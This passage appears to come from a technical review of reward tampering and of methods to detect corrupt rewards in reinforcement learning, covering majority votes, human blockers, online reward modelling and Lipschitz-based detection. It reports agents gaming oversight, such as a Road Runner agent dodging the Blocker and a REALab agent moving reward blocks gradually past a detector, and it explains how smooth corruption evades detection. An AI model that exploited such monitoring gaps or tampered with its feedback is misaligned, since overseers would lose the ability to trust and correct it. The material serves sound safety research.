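Suppose the designers have set q to 1 and the robot can learn about the shower in the kitchen, the hall and the bedroom. The shower's true reward is 0. If only the bedroom is corrupt and it reports 1, the correct answer wins by two votes to one. If the hall is corrupt too and also reports 1, the false answer wins by the same margin and the robot goes to the shower. The theorem still holds, because with two corrupt states q should have been 2 and the vote should have had five observers. But the robot can't tell from a two-to-one result which case it is in. If it also excludes states that disagree with the majority, it will exclude the kitchen, the only state that isn't corrupt.

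The risk of a wrong majority vote depends heavily on whether the errors have a common cause. If each of three observers has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, at least two are corrupt 2.8% of the time. With five observers, the chance that a majority is corrupt falls to 0.9%. But if there is a 10% chance that the agent has misled the supervisor behind all the reports, the vote fails 10% of the time regardless of the number of observers.

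Everitt and colleagues considered their assumption natural for faulty sensors, where corruption depends on where the agent is, but thought that errors in the supervisor's judgement would need different assumptions. They also assumed that the corruption in each state never changes, and left open what happens if the agent's actions can influence it. Assuming fixed corruption leaves out a large part of the tampering problem, since an agent that changes its user's preferences alters the feedback it will receive in every state.

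One could try to fit this into the model by making the user's condition part of the state, so that "in the kitchen with a hooked user" and "in the kitchen with an unhooked user" are separate states. Then half of all states are corrupt, because every state with a hooked user is. With N states, q is N/2, so a vote needs more than N observers, which is impossible. A trusted state could still help if the designers ask for the user's opinion of the games while they know the user isn't hooked.

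In terms of the earlier penalty calculations, a majority vote has perfect recall while at most q states are corrupt, but its recall can drop to zero beyond that. An ordinary agent trained on the winning answer gains nothing by corrupting a single observer, but it gains the full amount by corrupting a majority. Designers can at least see this loophole in advance because they chose q, whereas they may discover the gaps in a neural network only when an agent exploits them. Both criticisms from 2020 therefore apply to the 2017 paper, the one about costs to its trusted states and the one about loopholes to its majority votes.

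### Learning from actions, stories and evaluations

Everitt and colleagues used Theorem 19 to compare several ways an agent might learn what people value. Ordinary reinforcement learning does worst because the agent can observe each state's reward only from that state. Unless every state is trusted, the theorem's conditions therefore hold only if there is no corruption.

They considered *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* a borderline case. In this approach, the agent watches a person's actions to infer what they want. An action reveals something about the states it might lead to but little about distant ones, so a given state may have too few observers for a majority vote. Researchers disagreed about whether corrupt evidence could mislead such an agent. Some argued that the agent has no incentive to corrupt its observations because it uses them only as evidence about what the person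 wants.

The paper's counterexample has two states, and the agent may have a perceptual fault in state 2. Whenever it lets the person's action matter there, it sees them choose the action that favours staying. The person may prefer state 2, or they may be trying to get to state 1 while the agent keeps misperceiving their action. The paper sets the transition probabilities so that both explanations predict exactly the same observations, and state 1 provides no evidence either way. An agent that considers faults unlikely will stay in state 2 forever, even if the person prefers state 1. The paper says this example took much more effort to construct than the shower example, so these agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary ones.

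They judged two other approaches favourably. An agent that learns values from stories could have more than 2q observers for every state, because news reports, novels and films can reach it in many places and describe almost any situation. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning can meet the other condition, because a supervisor can evaluate any state while the agent is safely in the lab. They expected agents that combine several sources to be safest, and pointed out that people learn their values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents.

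The verdict on stories seems too optimistic. Hearing the same story in 100 rooms gives an agent 100 independent observations only if the errors arise in the rooms. A bias shared by the stories would affect all 100 votes, making them worth no more than one. Everitt and colleagues mention that the choice of stories might introduce systematic errors, and that an agent might find a state where it receives only stories about its own greatness. Their experiments didn't test learning from stories. They compared quantilisation with ordinary learning algorithms in small grid worlds, and none of the agents received decoupled feedback.

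### Relaxing the assumptions

Mancuso and colleagues later replaced the extra observers with an assumption that true rewards vary smoothly. In a 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues focused on design principles that would keep tampering from being useful to the agent.

Other algorithms don't need to know in advance how much corruption to expect. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) introduced algorithms of this kind whose performance declines gradually as total corruption rises. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) improved the guarantee. For problems with a limited number of states, regret over T episodes grows at worst roughly as √T + C, where C now stands for total corruption.

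If we ignore constants and each of 10,000 episodes can earn at most 1, a total corruption C of 50 gives a bound of about 150, or 1.5% of the maximum possible reward. If tampering adds 1 to the reward in every episode, C is 10,000 and the bound exceeds everything the agent could have earned. Better algorithms are unlikely to solve this problem, because *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) proves for its setting that regret must grow in proportion to C, up to logarithmic factors. These guarantees suit an outside attacker who can cause only limited corruption, but nothing keeps C small when the agent itself causes the corruption and training rewards it for doing so.

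Some methods don't need an honest majority. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies datasets in which only a small share of the examples is genuine. An algorithm can't always find the right answer in such data. If half of the examples are genuine and the other half are identical except for a large shift, nothing in the data shows which half is genuine. But the algorithm can often produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is nearly right, because false examples that closely resemble the genuine ones do little damage and those that differ a lot form their own cluster.

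A few verified examples are then enough to choose from the list, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. In the shower example, the list would contain the kitchen's 0 and the 1 from the hall and bedroom, and one trusted evaluation would decide between them. This could greatly reduce the work of checking, since the designers would need a handful of evaluations for a whole dataset instead of one for every state. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) extends the approach to crowds in which most workers are adversarial.

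According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), earlier algorithms could produce only rough lists, so methods that used verified examples to choose from them also had large errors. The results of Charikar and colleagues also assume that the genuine examples are independent draws from one distribution, but an agent in training influences which examples it gets by deciding which states to visit.

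Researchers have applied similar ideas to the comparisons used to train language models. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes training methods that tolerate a limited number of reversed comparisons, and this limit plays the same role as q. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) introduces a method that learns how far to trust each rater. It gives little weight to raters who answer at random and inverts the answers of those who are consistently wrong, so that even a hostile rater provides useful information. In simulated control tasks with unreliable raters, it learned good policies where a method that weighted everyone equally failed. But here too, the comparisons have a mirror-image explanation. In principle, reversing both the trust in every rater and the whole reward function would explain them equally well. The designers can use the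 ratings to divide the raters into two camps, but they need outside information to know which camp is honest.

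## People who watch training and correct bad rewards

Majority votes and trusted states both depend on someone outside the training process who knows which rewards are right. A person who watches the agent is the obvious choice. In one early proposal, this person blocks bad actions until a classifier can take over, and in another, they keep correcting the model that supplies the rewards.

### Blocking bad actions

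In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn a task without causing any catastrophes, which they define as actions that the overseer finds unacceptable even at the start of training. For example, a self-driving car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it may not hit a pedestrian. The agents in the paper can't tamper with their rewards, but the paper is relevant here because it measures how much effort human checks take, and because Uesato and colleagues cite it as an example of using feedback alone to discourage bad behaviour.

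The person sees each of the agent's actions before it takes effect. If an action would be catastrophic, the person sends a safe one to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty. The system stores each state and action with a label for whether the person intervened. A neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate these decisions, and once it does well on examples held back from its training, it permanently replaces the person. Saunders and colleagues set its threshold to miss as few catastrophes as possible, accepting some false alarms.

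The researchers tried this on three Atari games. Two of them watched for about four and a half hours, with the games slowed down so that they could react. An agent's death in an Atari game doesn't normally matter, so the researchers had to choose certain events to treat as catastrophic.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | the paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | no catastrophes |
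| Space Invaders | the agent shoots its own defensive barriers | no catastrophes |
| Road Runner | the agent loses a life on Level 1 | deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

With no oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

Road Runner is the closest of the three to the tampering problem, because the agent can gain by getting past the Blocker. If it dies at the right moment, it repeats part of Level 1, where it earns more points than it would on Level 2. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for 16 million frames. Then the agent started running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data probably contained nothing like this, and the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues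 spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. The repair was quick, but they had to notice the problem first, and some deaths remained.

The experiments also complicate the deterrence condition. For comparison, some agents received the penalty but were not blocked. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so an agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe, yet these agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, the reason was forgetting. An agent that avoids the bottom of the screen no longer experiences the penalty, and further training can overwrite what it learned. After one agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and three in ten. Even when a penalty removes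 the incentive to tamper, the detector may therefore need to keep running long after the tampering seems to have stopped.

### The price of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time C needed to train a Blocker as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the person sees for each catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

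The person needed so little time only because a new agent blunders constantly. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the catastrophe, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that was already this careful would have taken 110 days of uninterrupted watching. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the catastrophe is walking off a ledge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and the estimated time for the person is at least a year. The researchers concluded that their method wouldn't scale to other Atari games, let alone to anything more complex.

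The same formula gives a longer review time for tampering. Suppose the personal assistant manipulates its user in one conversation out of 10,000, and a reviewer needs five minutes to judge each conversation. Finding 120 examples would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. As tampering becomes rarer, each remaining case takes longer to find, so a system that tampers rarely but seriously requires the most review time.

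To save labour, Saunders and colleagues suggest that an agent could seek out catastrophes early in training, perhaps in a simulation, which lowers ρ. The person could also take a break while the agent is in familiar, safe territory. But then an alarm has to call them back before any new kind of catastrophe, so the loophole may move from the Blocker to the alarm. Random audits avoid this problem, but they can't stop a catastrophe that happens when nobody is watching.

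According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), systems that train robots with human help generally still rely on an operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. The paper proposes giving these jobs to a second agent that learns alongside the robot, while keeping the human operator as a backup.

### Correcting the reward model

The method of Leike and colleagues needs far fewer judgements because the person doesn't have to see every action. They only train a reward model, which then scores everything the agent does. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested this on nine games. An annotator sees two clips of play, each less than two seconds long, and picks the better one. If the reward model assigns total rewards of R₁ and R₂ to the clips, its predicted probability that the annotator prefers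 the first is

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the reward model scores one clip 2 points higher than another, it predicts an 88% chance that the annotator will prefer that clip. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the annotator's choices, while the agent learns to maximise the predicted reward. The largest schedule used 6,800 comparisons, or about nine hours of work at 750 an hour. The clips covered less than 1% of the agent's 50 million steps.

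To see what the continuing feedback contributed, Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. None of the new agents did significantly better than the original ones, even though they had a finished reward model from the start. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. The predicted reward rose sharply during training while the true game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the frozen model wrongly scored highly.

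With *online feedback*, the annotator keeps judging new clips while the agent trains. When the agent starts to exploit a mistake in the reward model, the annotator sees clips of the exploit and prefers the alternatives, so the reward model lowers the exploit's score. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. With online feedback, performance sometimes dipped, especially when the labels contained errors, but it recovered.

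An annotator can correct a common exploit sooner than a rare one. Comparisons became less frequent during training, and by the end the schedule called for about five pairs of clips per 100,000 steps. Those ten clips, if chosen at random, would almost certainly include an exploit that takes up half of the agent's play, but would have only about a 10% chance of including one that takes up 1%. The agent would play for about a million steps on average before the annotator saw an example of the rarer exploit.

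That delay does little harm in Atari, where the annotator's judgement doesn't depend on what the agent has done. But the assistant's user may already be hooked on games before anyone shows them a clip of how it happened, and may then no longer object. Online feedback therefore helps against tampering only if the annotator can still object after the first few cases.

The Atari evidence is also about gaming, since the agents exploited errors in the reward model but could not alter it or influence the annotator. In most of the experiments, the annotator was a program that read the true score. People who correct rewards can also introduce corruption. The human annotators made mistakes in 5–10% of their comparisons, and some rewarded the wrong thing. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could do well by missing the ball and getting an easy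 hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive.

### Judging behaviour before it happens

Online feedback arrives after the agent has done something wrong. Leike and colleagues therefore also want *off-policy feedback*, which covers behaviour that the agent hasn't tried. The user can describe likely pitfalls in advance, or a model of the environment can generate hypothetical cases for the user to judge. If the designers ask the assistant's user about the games before the assistant has had any influence, the answer serves the same purpose as a report from a trusted state.

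Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a working version called ReQueST. It first learns a model of how the environment behaves. It then searches this model for imaginary sequences of actions and asks the user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. There are four kinds of query:

- sequences on which several copies of the reward model disagree
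- sequences with the highest predicted reward, which may turn out to be reward hacks
- sequences with the lowest predicted reward, which add examples of unsafe states
- sequences unlike anything the user has labelled so far.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map without falling into a trap. The first demonstrations showed neutral positions in the lower left and good ones at the goal, further up and to the right. The reward model extrapolated that positions beyond the goal in the same direction would be even better. Queries chosen to maximise predicted reward therefore showed the user positions in the far corner. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before any agent could exploit it. The finished reward model identified every unsafe state in the test data, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents from the comparison methods, which could query the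 user only about behaviour that had occurred, failed 75% of the time.

It isn't clear that the queries that look for reward hacks caused this. When Reddy and colleagues removed each kind of query in turn, only removing the first kind hurt performance on the map. All their users were also programs that knew the right answer. In a car racing game, some of the imaginary sequences were incomprehensible until the researchers forced them to stay close to real driving. A query has to be unusual enough to reveal an unknown hack but ordinary enough for a person to understand.

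*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the idea with real people. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated arena so that a neural network could learn to imitate it, and another 10 hours judging clips the network generated, drawing a curve to rate each moment. In a version where the agent could fall off the edge, training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than ordinary reinforcement learning, and the contractors' mistakes were the main reason the number didn't get close to zero. Most of the labour went into building the model rather than judging its clips.

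Another version of the arena borrowed REALab's reward blocks and treated touching them as unsafe. The contractors drew negative rewards for moments when the agent came near a block. They were therefore detecting tampering in the strict sense, but they knew exactly which objects to protect. Rahtz and colleagues say their central assumption is that a person can recognise behaviour that is unsafe or about to become so. The learned environment also has to reproduce the unsafe effect. If nobody in the exploration data ever became addicted to a game, the model is unlikely to simulate addiction.

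Uesato and colleagues describe a simpler arrangement in which the agent sends its supervisor a text description of each action and receives a score before carrying it out. The action can't corrupt a score already given. They call this impractical because the agent has to wait for a person at every step, and they present their decoupled method as a way to get a similar benefit without the wait. Their warning about loopholes also applies to the methods of Saunders and Reddy. Scoring in advance doesn't close these loopholes, because a supervisor can approve a harmful action if its description sounds harmless.

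### What a better reward model can't fix

Leike and colleagues expect tampering to call for secure software, hardware and feedback, and not just a better reward model, because an agent might interfere with any of four things:

- the feedback that trains the reward model
- the observations that the reward model scores
- the code that runs it
- the place in memory that holds the resulting number.

They mention that players can run arbitrary code from inside the game Super Mario World, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score. In 2018 they considered such examples somewhat contrived and thought the danger would depend on how carefully engineers followed good software design.

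One of their other proposals does change the incentive, by having an agent that plans ahead evaluate each possible future with its *current* reward model. The agent then gains nothing by altering the reward model, because the unaltered model scores the outcome. This addresses tampering with the reward function, but hiding a botched errand from the user would still increase the agent's reward if the current reward model has only the information the user has.

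For loopholes in the reward model itself, Leike and colleagues suggest *adversarial training*. The designers train agents to find weaknesses, and the user labels what the agents find. In the labour formula, this lowers ρ by producing failures on demand. Leike and colleagues warn that even if the method works, it might require more feedback than anyone can provide.

Designers also need some way to tell whether the result is good enough. One suggestion is to split the agent in two, so that one part writes a readable plan and the other carries it out once the user approves. Another is to have a third party hold a secret set of tests. Formal proofs could in principle rule out certain behaviour. But if the designers can't define "no manipulation" and instead train a model to recognise it, the proof is only as good as that model, and an agent trained against the model can find its loopholes, as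 happened with the frozen reward models.

### Using helpers to make checks cheaper

People can compare two clips of Pong in a few seconds, but comparing novels or designs for a computer network takes much longer. *Recursive reward modelling*, also from Leike and colleagues, is meant to keep checks feasible as tasks get harder. The user first trains a simple agent with ordinary feedback. That agent then helps the user evaluate a more capable one, which helps with the next, and so on. For an agent that writes fantasy novels, one helper might summarise the plot, another check the grammar and a third follow how the characters develop. The user judges the novel from these reports without reading all of it.

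The approach assumes that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it, and therefore that each helper's job is simpler than the job it helps to check. For the personal assistant, a helper could compare the user's habits before and after training and report that the user now plays games for six hours a day, which no single rating would show.

Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate from one level to the next. Suppose, as a toy example, that each level adds 5 percentage points of error to some multiple of the error from the level below. If the multiple is one half, the error never exceeds 10%, however many levels there are. If it is one and a half, the error is 5% at the first level, 12.5% at the second and 66% at the fifth. Leike and colleagues hope to keep the multiple low by using several helpers at once, or by training helpers to look for each other's mistakes.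 But they also suggest that the agents might share parameters or even be copies of one another. Their errors would then have a common cause, which also defeats a majority vote.

The helpers can also fail to check some aspect of the novel, which leaves the next agent free to handle that aspect in whatever way raises its score. Leike and colleagues propose using one agent to divide up the evaluation and another to point out what is missing, which helps if the second agent notices things that the first one doesn't.

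### How well assisted people check

In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read transcripts of AI sessions, with no record of what the system had actually done, and tried to tell real compliance with instructions from false or partial compliance. They agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their majority vote didn't correctly identify any of the 15 compliant responses, so a training process that penalised every response the panel failed to clear would have penalised all 15. The evidence is weak, since there were only 29 pairs of sessions and the task was deliberately difficult.

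Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran a much larger test at Google DeepMind. Their raters checked 1,918 factual sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time and a majority vote 80.6%, while an AI rater with a search engine reached 87.7%. Accuracy was highest when the AI rater decided the cases where it was confident and passed the other 280 to people, who were better at those (71.3% against 60.5%). This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when the people also saw evidence that the AI had found.

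The division of labour saves a lot of time. People produced about 25 ratings an hour, and each sentence received 5.5 ratings on average, so a majority vote took about 13 minutes of work per sentence. Checking every sentence would take roughly 420 hours, while checking only the 280 difficult ones would take about 61 hours. Each rating took about 30 times as long as a comparison of two Atari clips.

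The saving also creates an obvious potential loophole, because no person would check the sentences where the AI rater was confident. The published figures imply that the rater made about 236 errors, around 125 of them in those sentences. Jain and colleagues didn't train a model against their raters, so their experiment doesn't show how quickly one would learn to exploit these errors.

The form of the help matters too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda from Google DeepMind, warns that a person who receives a persuasive explanation along with the answer may defer to the AI, which defeats the purpose of having a person there. Jain and colleagues found that raters did rely too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence. Raters who saw only search results and quotations did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was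 wrong.

As the raters became more experienced, even the quotations stopped helping them, and the forms of assistance that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate. Designers who rely on assisted raters would therefore have to keep checking whether the assistance works, which requires a supply of cases where they already know the right answer.

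## Finding corrupt rewards by their sudden jumps

Every method so far needs someone who knows what the right reward would have been, or enough independent reports for the correct ones to outnumber the wrong ones. Some errors can be spotted without either. If a thermometer reads 20 degrees in the kitchen, 21 in the hall and 400 in the doorway between them, the last reading is obviously wrong. Mancuso and colleagues used this idea to find corrupt rewards. Their method needs a measure of how far apart two states are, but no human checks or trusted states.

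### Smooth rewards and spiky corruption

Let d(s, s′) be the distance between two states, for example the number of moves it takes to get from one to the other. The method assumes that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than this distance:

|R(s) − R(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′)

Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz continuous with constant 1. If two observed rewards break the rule, at least one of them must be corrupt. Call this a conflict, and call a state honest if its observed reward is the true one. A state's *violation count* is the number of other states it conflicts with. (The paper also defines a total violation, which adds up how far the conflicts exceed the limit. The printed formula has "min" where the text implies "max", so the count is safer to use.)

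A corrupt reward MDP is *spiky* if it meets three conditions:

1. The true rewards obey the distance rule everywhere.
2. Every corrupt state conflicts with at least one honest state.
3. Every corrupt state has a higher violation count than every honest state.

Smoothness alone is not enough to avoid the No Free Lunch theorem of Everitt and colleagues, because the mirror image of a world with smooth, honest rewards is just as smooth. The second condition rules out the mirror image because nearly all of its states are corrupt but none conflict.

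### Why the algorithm finds exactly the corrupt states

Algorithm 1 of the paper takes the observed rewards and the distances, and works as follows:

1. Sort the states by violation count, highest first.
2. Take the next state on the list and check whether it conflicts with any state that the algorithm hasn't flagged.
3. If it does, flag it as corrupt and return to step 2. If it doesn't, stop.

By the third condition, all the corrupt states come before the honest ones in the list, so when the algorithm reaches a corrupt state, it hasn't flagged any honest state. By the second condition, the corrupt state conflicts with one of these honest states, so the algorithm flags the corrupt state. When the algorithm reaches the first honest state, only honest states remain unflagged. By the first condition, they can't conflict with each other, so the algorithm stops, having flagged every corrupt state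 and no honest one.

The designers don't need to know how many states are corrupt, whereas the majority votes of 2017 required an upper limit, q, on that number. But the third condition serves a similar purpose to a vote. When two states conflict, at least one must be corrupt, but the conflict doesn't show which. The algorithm picks the state with more conflicts, and the designers have to assume that this is the corrupt one.

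### The Corners grid

Mancuso and colleagues tested the method on small grids. In Corners, a 5-by-5 grid, the agent starts in one corner and the best cell, the goal, is in the opposite corner. The other two corners are corrupt. Each has a true reward of 6 but shows 11, more than the goal's 10. The distance between two cells is the number of horizontal and vertical moves between them.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
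|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 6 (start) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6, shows 11 |
| Row 2 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Row 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Row 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Row 5 | 6, shows 11 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 (goal) |

The true rewards change by at most 1 per move, so they obey the rule. The 11 in the top right corner breaks it and conflicts with eight other cells. Both cells next to it would have to show at least 10, but they show 6 and 7. All three cells at a distance of two fall short of the 9 they would need. At a distance of three, the cells showing 6 and 7 conflict with the corner, but those showing 8 and 9 don't. At a distance of four, only the start conflicts with it.

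The bottom left corner also has eight conflicts, by symmetry. The two corrupt corners don't conflict with each other because they show the same number. An honest cell can conflict only with the corrupt corners, so no honest cell has more than two conflicts. The algorithm therefore flags both corners first. It stops at the next cell, whose only conflicts are with cells it has already flagged.

The count can also point to the wrong cell. Suppose corruption raises the reward of every cell except the goal by 5, a case that isn't in the paper. The goal still shows 10, but the cells around it now show 13 and 14. The goal has five conflicts and every other cell has at most one, so the algorithm flags the only uncorrupted cell on the grid.

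### What to put in place of a corrupt reward

Once the method has flagged a state, it still needs a reward to train on. The distance rule supplies one. If an honest state s′ has reward R(s′), the true reward of a flagged state s can't be lower than R(s′) − d(s, s′). The best lower bound is the highest of these numbers:

L(s) = the maximum of R(s′) − d(s, s′) over all honest states s′

The cell below the top right corner has a reward of 7 and is one move away, so the corner must be worth at least 6. No other cell gives a higher minimum, so the algorithm replaces the corner's 11 with 6, which happens to be the true reward. The same rule gives an upper bound of 7, because the cell to the left has a reward of 6.

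The lower bound is useful because it never makes a corrupt state look better than it is. If at least one truly optimal policy avoids corrupt states, replacing those states' rewards with the lower bound leaves that policy's return unchanged. No other policy's return rises, so none can exceed it. A policy that is optimal for the replaced rewards is therefore also optimal for the true ones, and designers can use the replaced rewards with any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

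Corners meets this requirement. The best route stays as close as possible to the diagonal from start to goal and returns 64 over eight steps. No route through the top right corner would return more than 59, even if that corner were worth its upper bound of 7.

If every optimal policy passes through a corrupt state, the agent may learn a worse policy, but the loss is limited. Each visit that the optimal policy makes to a corrupt state can add at most U(s) − L(s) to the regret, where U(s) and L(s) are the upper and lower bounds on the state's true reward. For a supervisor who can make only a few checks, Mancuso and colleagues propose asking about the states where the answers would most reduce the regret bound. For example, if state A has a gap of 1 between its bounds and the best policy might visit it five times, asking about A could remove up to 5 from the regret bound. If state B has a gap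 of 4 but the policy would visit it only once, asking about B could remove up to 4. The supervisor should therefore check A first, even though B's reward is more uncertain.

David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, later worked on a similar problem. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that can learn about rewards only by asking an expert. The method finds the two plausible policies whose difference in return is most uncertain, then asks the question whose answer would be most informative about this difference. In the paper's example, a robot gathering food has two plausible routes. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot has to ask only about the apple and the corn. It needs two questions, while common methods would ask four. The expert always gives usable answers, so the method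 reduces the number of checks but doesn't protect them from tampering.

### Detecting corruption during exploration

Algorithm 1 needs the observed reward of every state, which an agent in training doesn't have at first. A second, online algorithm looks for conflicts among the states the agent has visited so far and revises the rewards as the agent explores.

This requires the stronger assumption that corrupt states stand out in an incomplete map as well as in the finished one. An agent that walked along the top row of Corners from the start could identify the corner as corrupt, because the corner conflicts with all four cells the agent has just passed, and each of those conflicts only with the corner. But if the agent began right next to the corner, after one move it would know only two cells, showing 6 and 11, with one conflict each. The algorithm couldn't tell which of them is corrupt,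 and if it guessed wrong, it would keep the 11 and replace the 6.

In the Corners experiment, ordinary training produced a policy with an observed return of 73 and a true return of 48. Those figures match a path along the edge through three cells worth 6, followed by five steps in a corner with an observed reward of 11. With the detection method, the agent reached the true optimum of 64, but training took 57,000 episodes, compared with 31,410 on clean rewards. In a second grid called OnTheWay, which has corrupt cells in the middle, the method again reached 64 but needed 94,380 episodes instead of 45,310.

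So the method roughly doubled the amount of training but used no human labour, and Uesato and colleagues' complaint about burdensome checks doesn't fit it well. Larger environments would require more computation. Finding the conflicts on a 25-cell grid means comparing 300 pairs of cells, but a million states make about 500 billion pairs, and most interesting tasks have far more than a million states. A practical version would have to compare samples of states, which the proof doesn't cover.

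### Noise and honest jumps

Mancuso and colleagues caution that the method is vulnerable to noise. In the Corners grid, trouble could start with an error as small as the goal showing a reward of 10.01 instead of 10. The cell above it shows 9, so the two rewards would differ by 1.01 at a distance of 1, and the cells would conflict. The goal would also conflict with the next two cells in its column and with three cells in its row. After flagging the two corrupt corners, the algorithm would reach the goal, find these six conflicts and flag it too. The goal's reward would drop to the lower bound of 8, and the agent would learn to stay on the neighbouring cells worth 9.

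A margin fixes this case. If a difference counts as a conflict only when it exceeds the distance by more than 0.5, the goal passes, and each corrupt corner still has its eight conflicts. But the margin has to be wider than the noise, and corruption smaller than the margin may go unnoticed.

True rewards can also jump, because many tasks give no reward until the agent succeeds. On a 5-by-5 grid with a reward of 10 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, the goal conflicts with all 24 other cells. The algorithm would flag it and replace the 10 with −1, so the agent would learn to avoid the goal. The designers could increase the distances enough to allow the 10, but that would also have allowed the false 11 in Corners.

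*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the true reward in some applications has regions where it isn't smooth, although researchers often assume smooth rewards because neural networks learn them more easily. The paper's method treats data from these regions as outliers, which improves learning elsewhere but not in the regions themselves. For example, a house robot's true reward might drop sharply at the edge of a staircase, where the robot most needs to learn the reward correctly.

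### Corruption without a jump

The opposite error, missing a false reward, matters more for tampering. A false reward that rises gradually towards its peak never breaks the distance rule. The following counterexample uses the Corners grid and is not from the paper.

Suppose only the top right corner is a source of corruption, but it affects the cells around it. Each cell's observed reward is the larger of its true reward and 11 minus its distance from that corner. The table gives the observed rewards, with the true reward in brackets where it differs.

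| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 7 (6) | 8 (6) | 9 (6) | 10 (6) | 11 (6) |
| Row 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 (7) | 9 (7) | 10 (7) |
| Row 3 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 (8) |
| Row 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Row 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

Nine cells are now corrupt, but there are no conflicts. The true rewards and 11 minus the distance each change by at most 1 per move, so the larger of the two does too. Every cell therefore has a violation count of 0, and the algorithm stops at once without flagging anything.

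An agent that walks along the top row and stays in the corner observes a return of 82, while the route with the highest true return shows at most 67. Training therefore still favours the corner, although the true return there is 48. The smooth corruption makes the corner more attractive than the original spike did, when the observed return was 73, because the agent now collects inflated rewards on the way.

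This doesn't contradict the proof, since the example breaks the second condition. But the designers can't tell that it does, because the table looks identical to one from a clean grid with two good corners.

The distance rule does limit smooth corruption to some extent. The corner can show 11 without a conflict only if eight other cells are also corrupted, whereas a spike needs no other corrupted cells. As long as one cell on the grid still shows its true reward, the corner can't show more than 14 without a conflict, because no cell's true reward plus its distance from the corner exceeds 14. The method therefore caps G, the gain from undetected tampering in the deterrence condition, even where its recall is zero. The cap is higher when the nearest state that shows its true reward is further away, so it limits G least in environments where tampering affects large regions at once.

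Gradual corruption is a realistic case. Suppose the personal assistant gets its user hooked on games over two months, and their rating of a day of games rises gradually from 3 to 9. If the designers allow ratings to change by 1 per day, a rise of 0.1 per day is well within the limit. In REALab, one agent got past a neural network detector by moving the reward blocks "a little bit at a time". That detector didn't use the distance rule, but the rule could also miss this kind of tampering, because a score that depends on a block's position usually changes smoothly as the block moves.

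The criticism about loopholes applies to Mancuso and colleagues more clearly than the one about cost, because their detector catches all corrupt rewards that change suddenly but none that change gradually.

### Where the distance comes from

Counting moves gives the distance between two cells on a grid, but the distance between a user who plays chess once a week and one who plays games for six hours a day is much less clear. Mancuso and colleagues called for methods that learn the distance measure, and other researchers have since developed several for different purposes.

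*Learning the Minimum Action Distance* (Steccanella, Evans and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for learning the smallest number of actions needed to get from one state to another, using recorded sequences of states without rewards or actions. *Learning Temporal Distances* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a distance from the probability that an agent starting in one state will reach another. This distance also works when the environment is partly random, and it doesn't require a reward function either.

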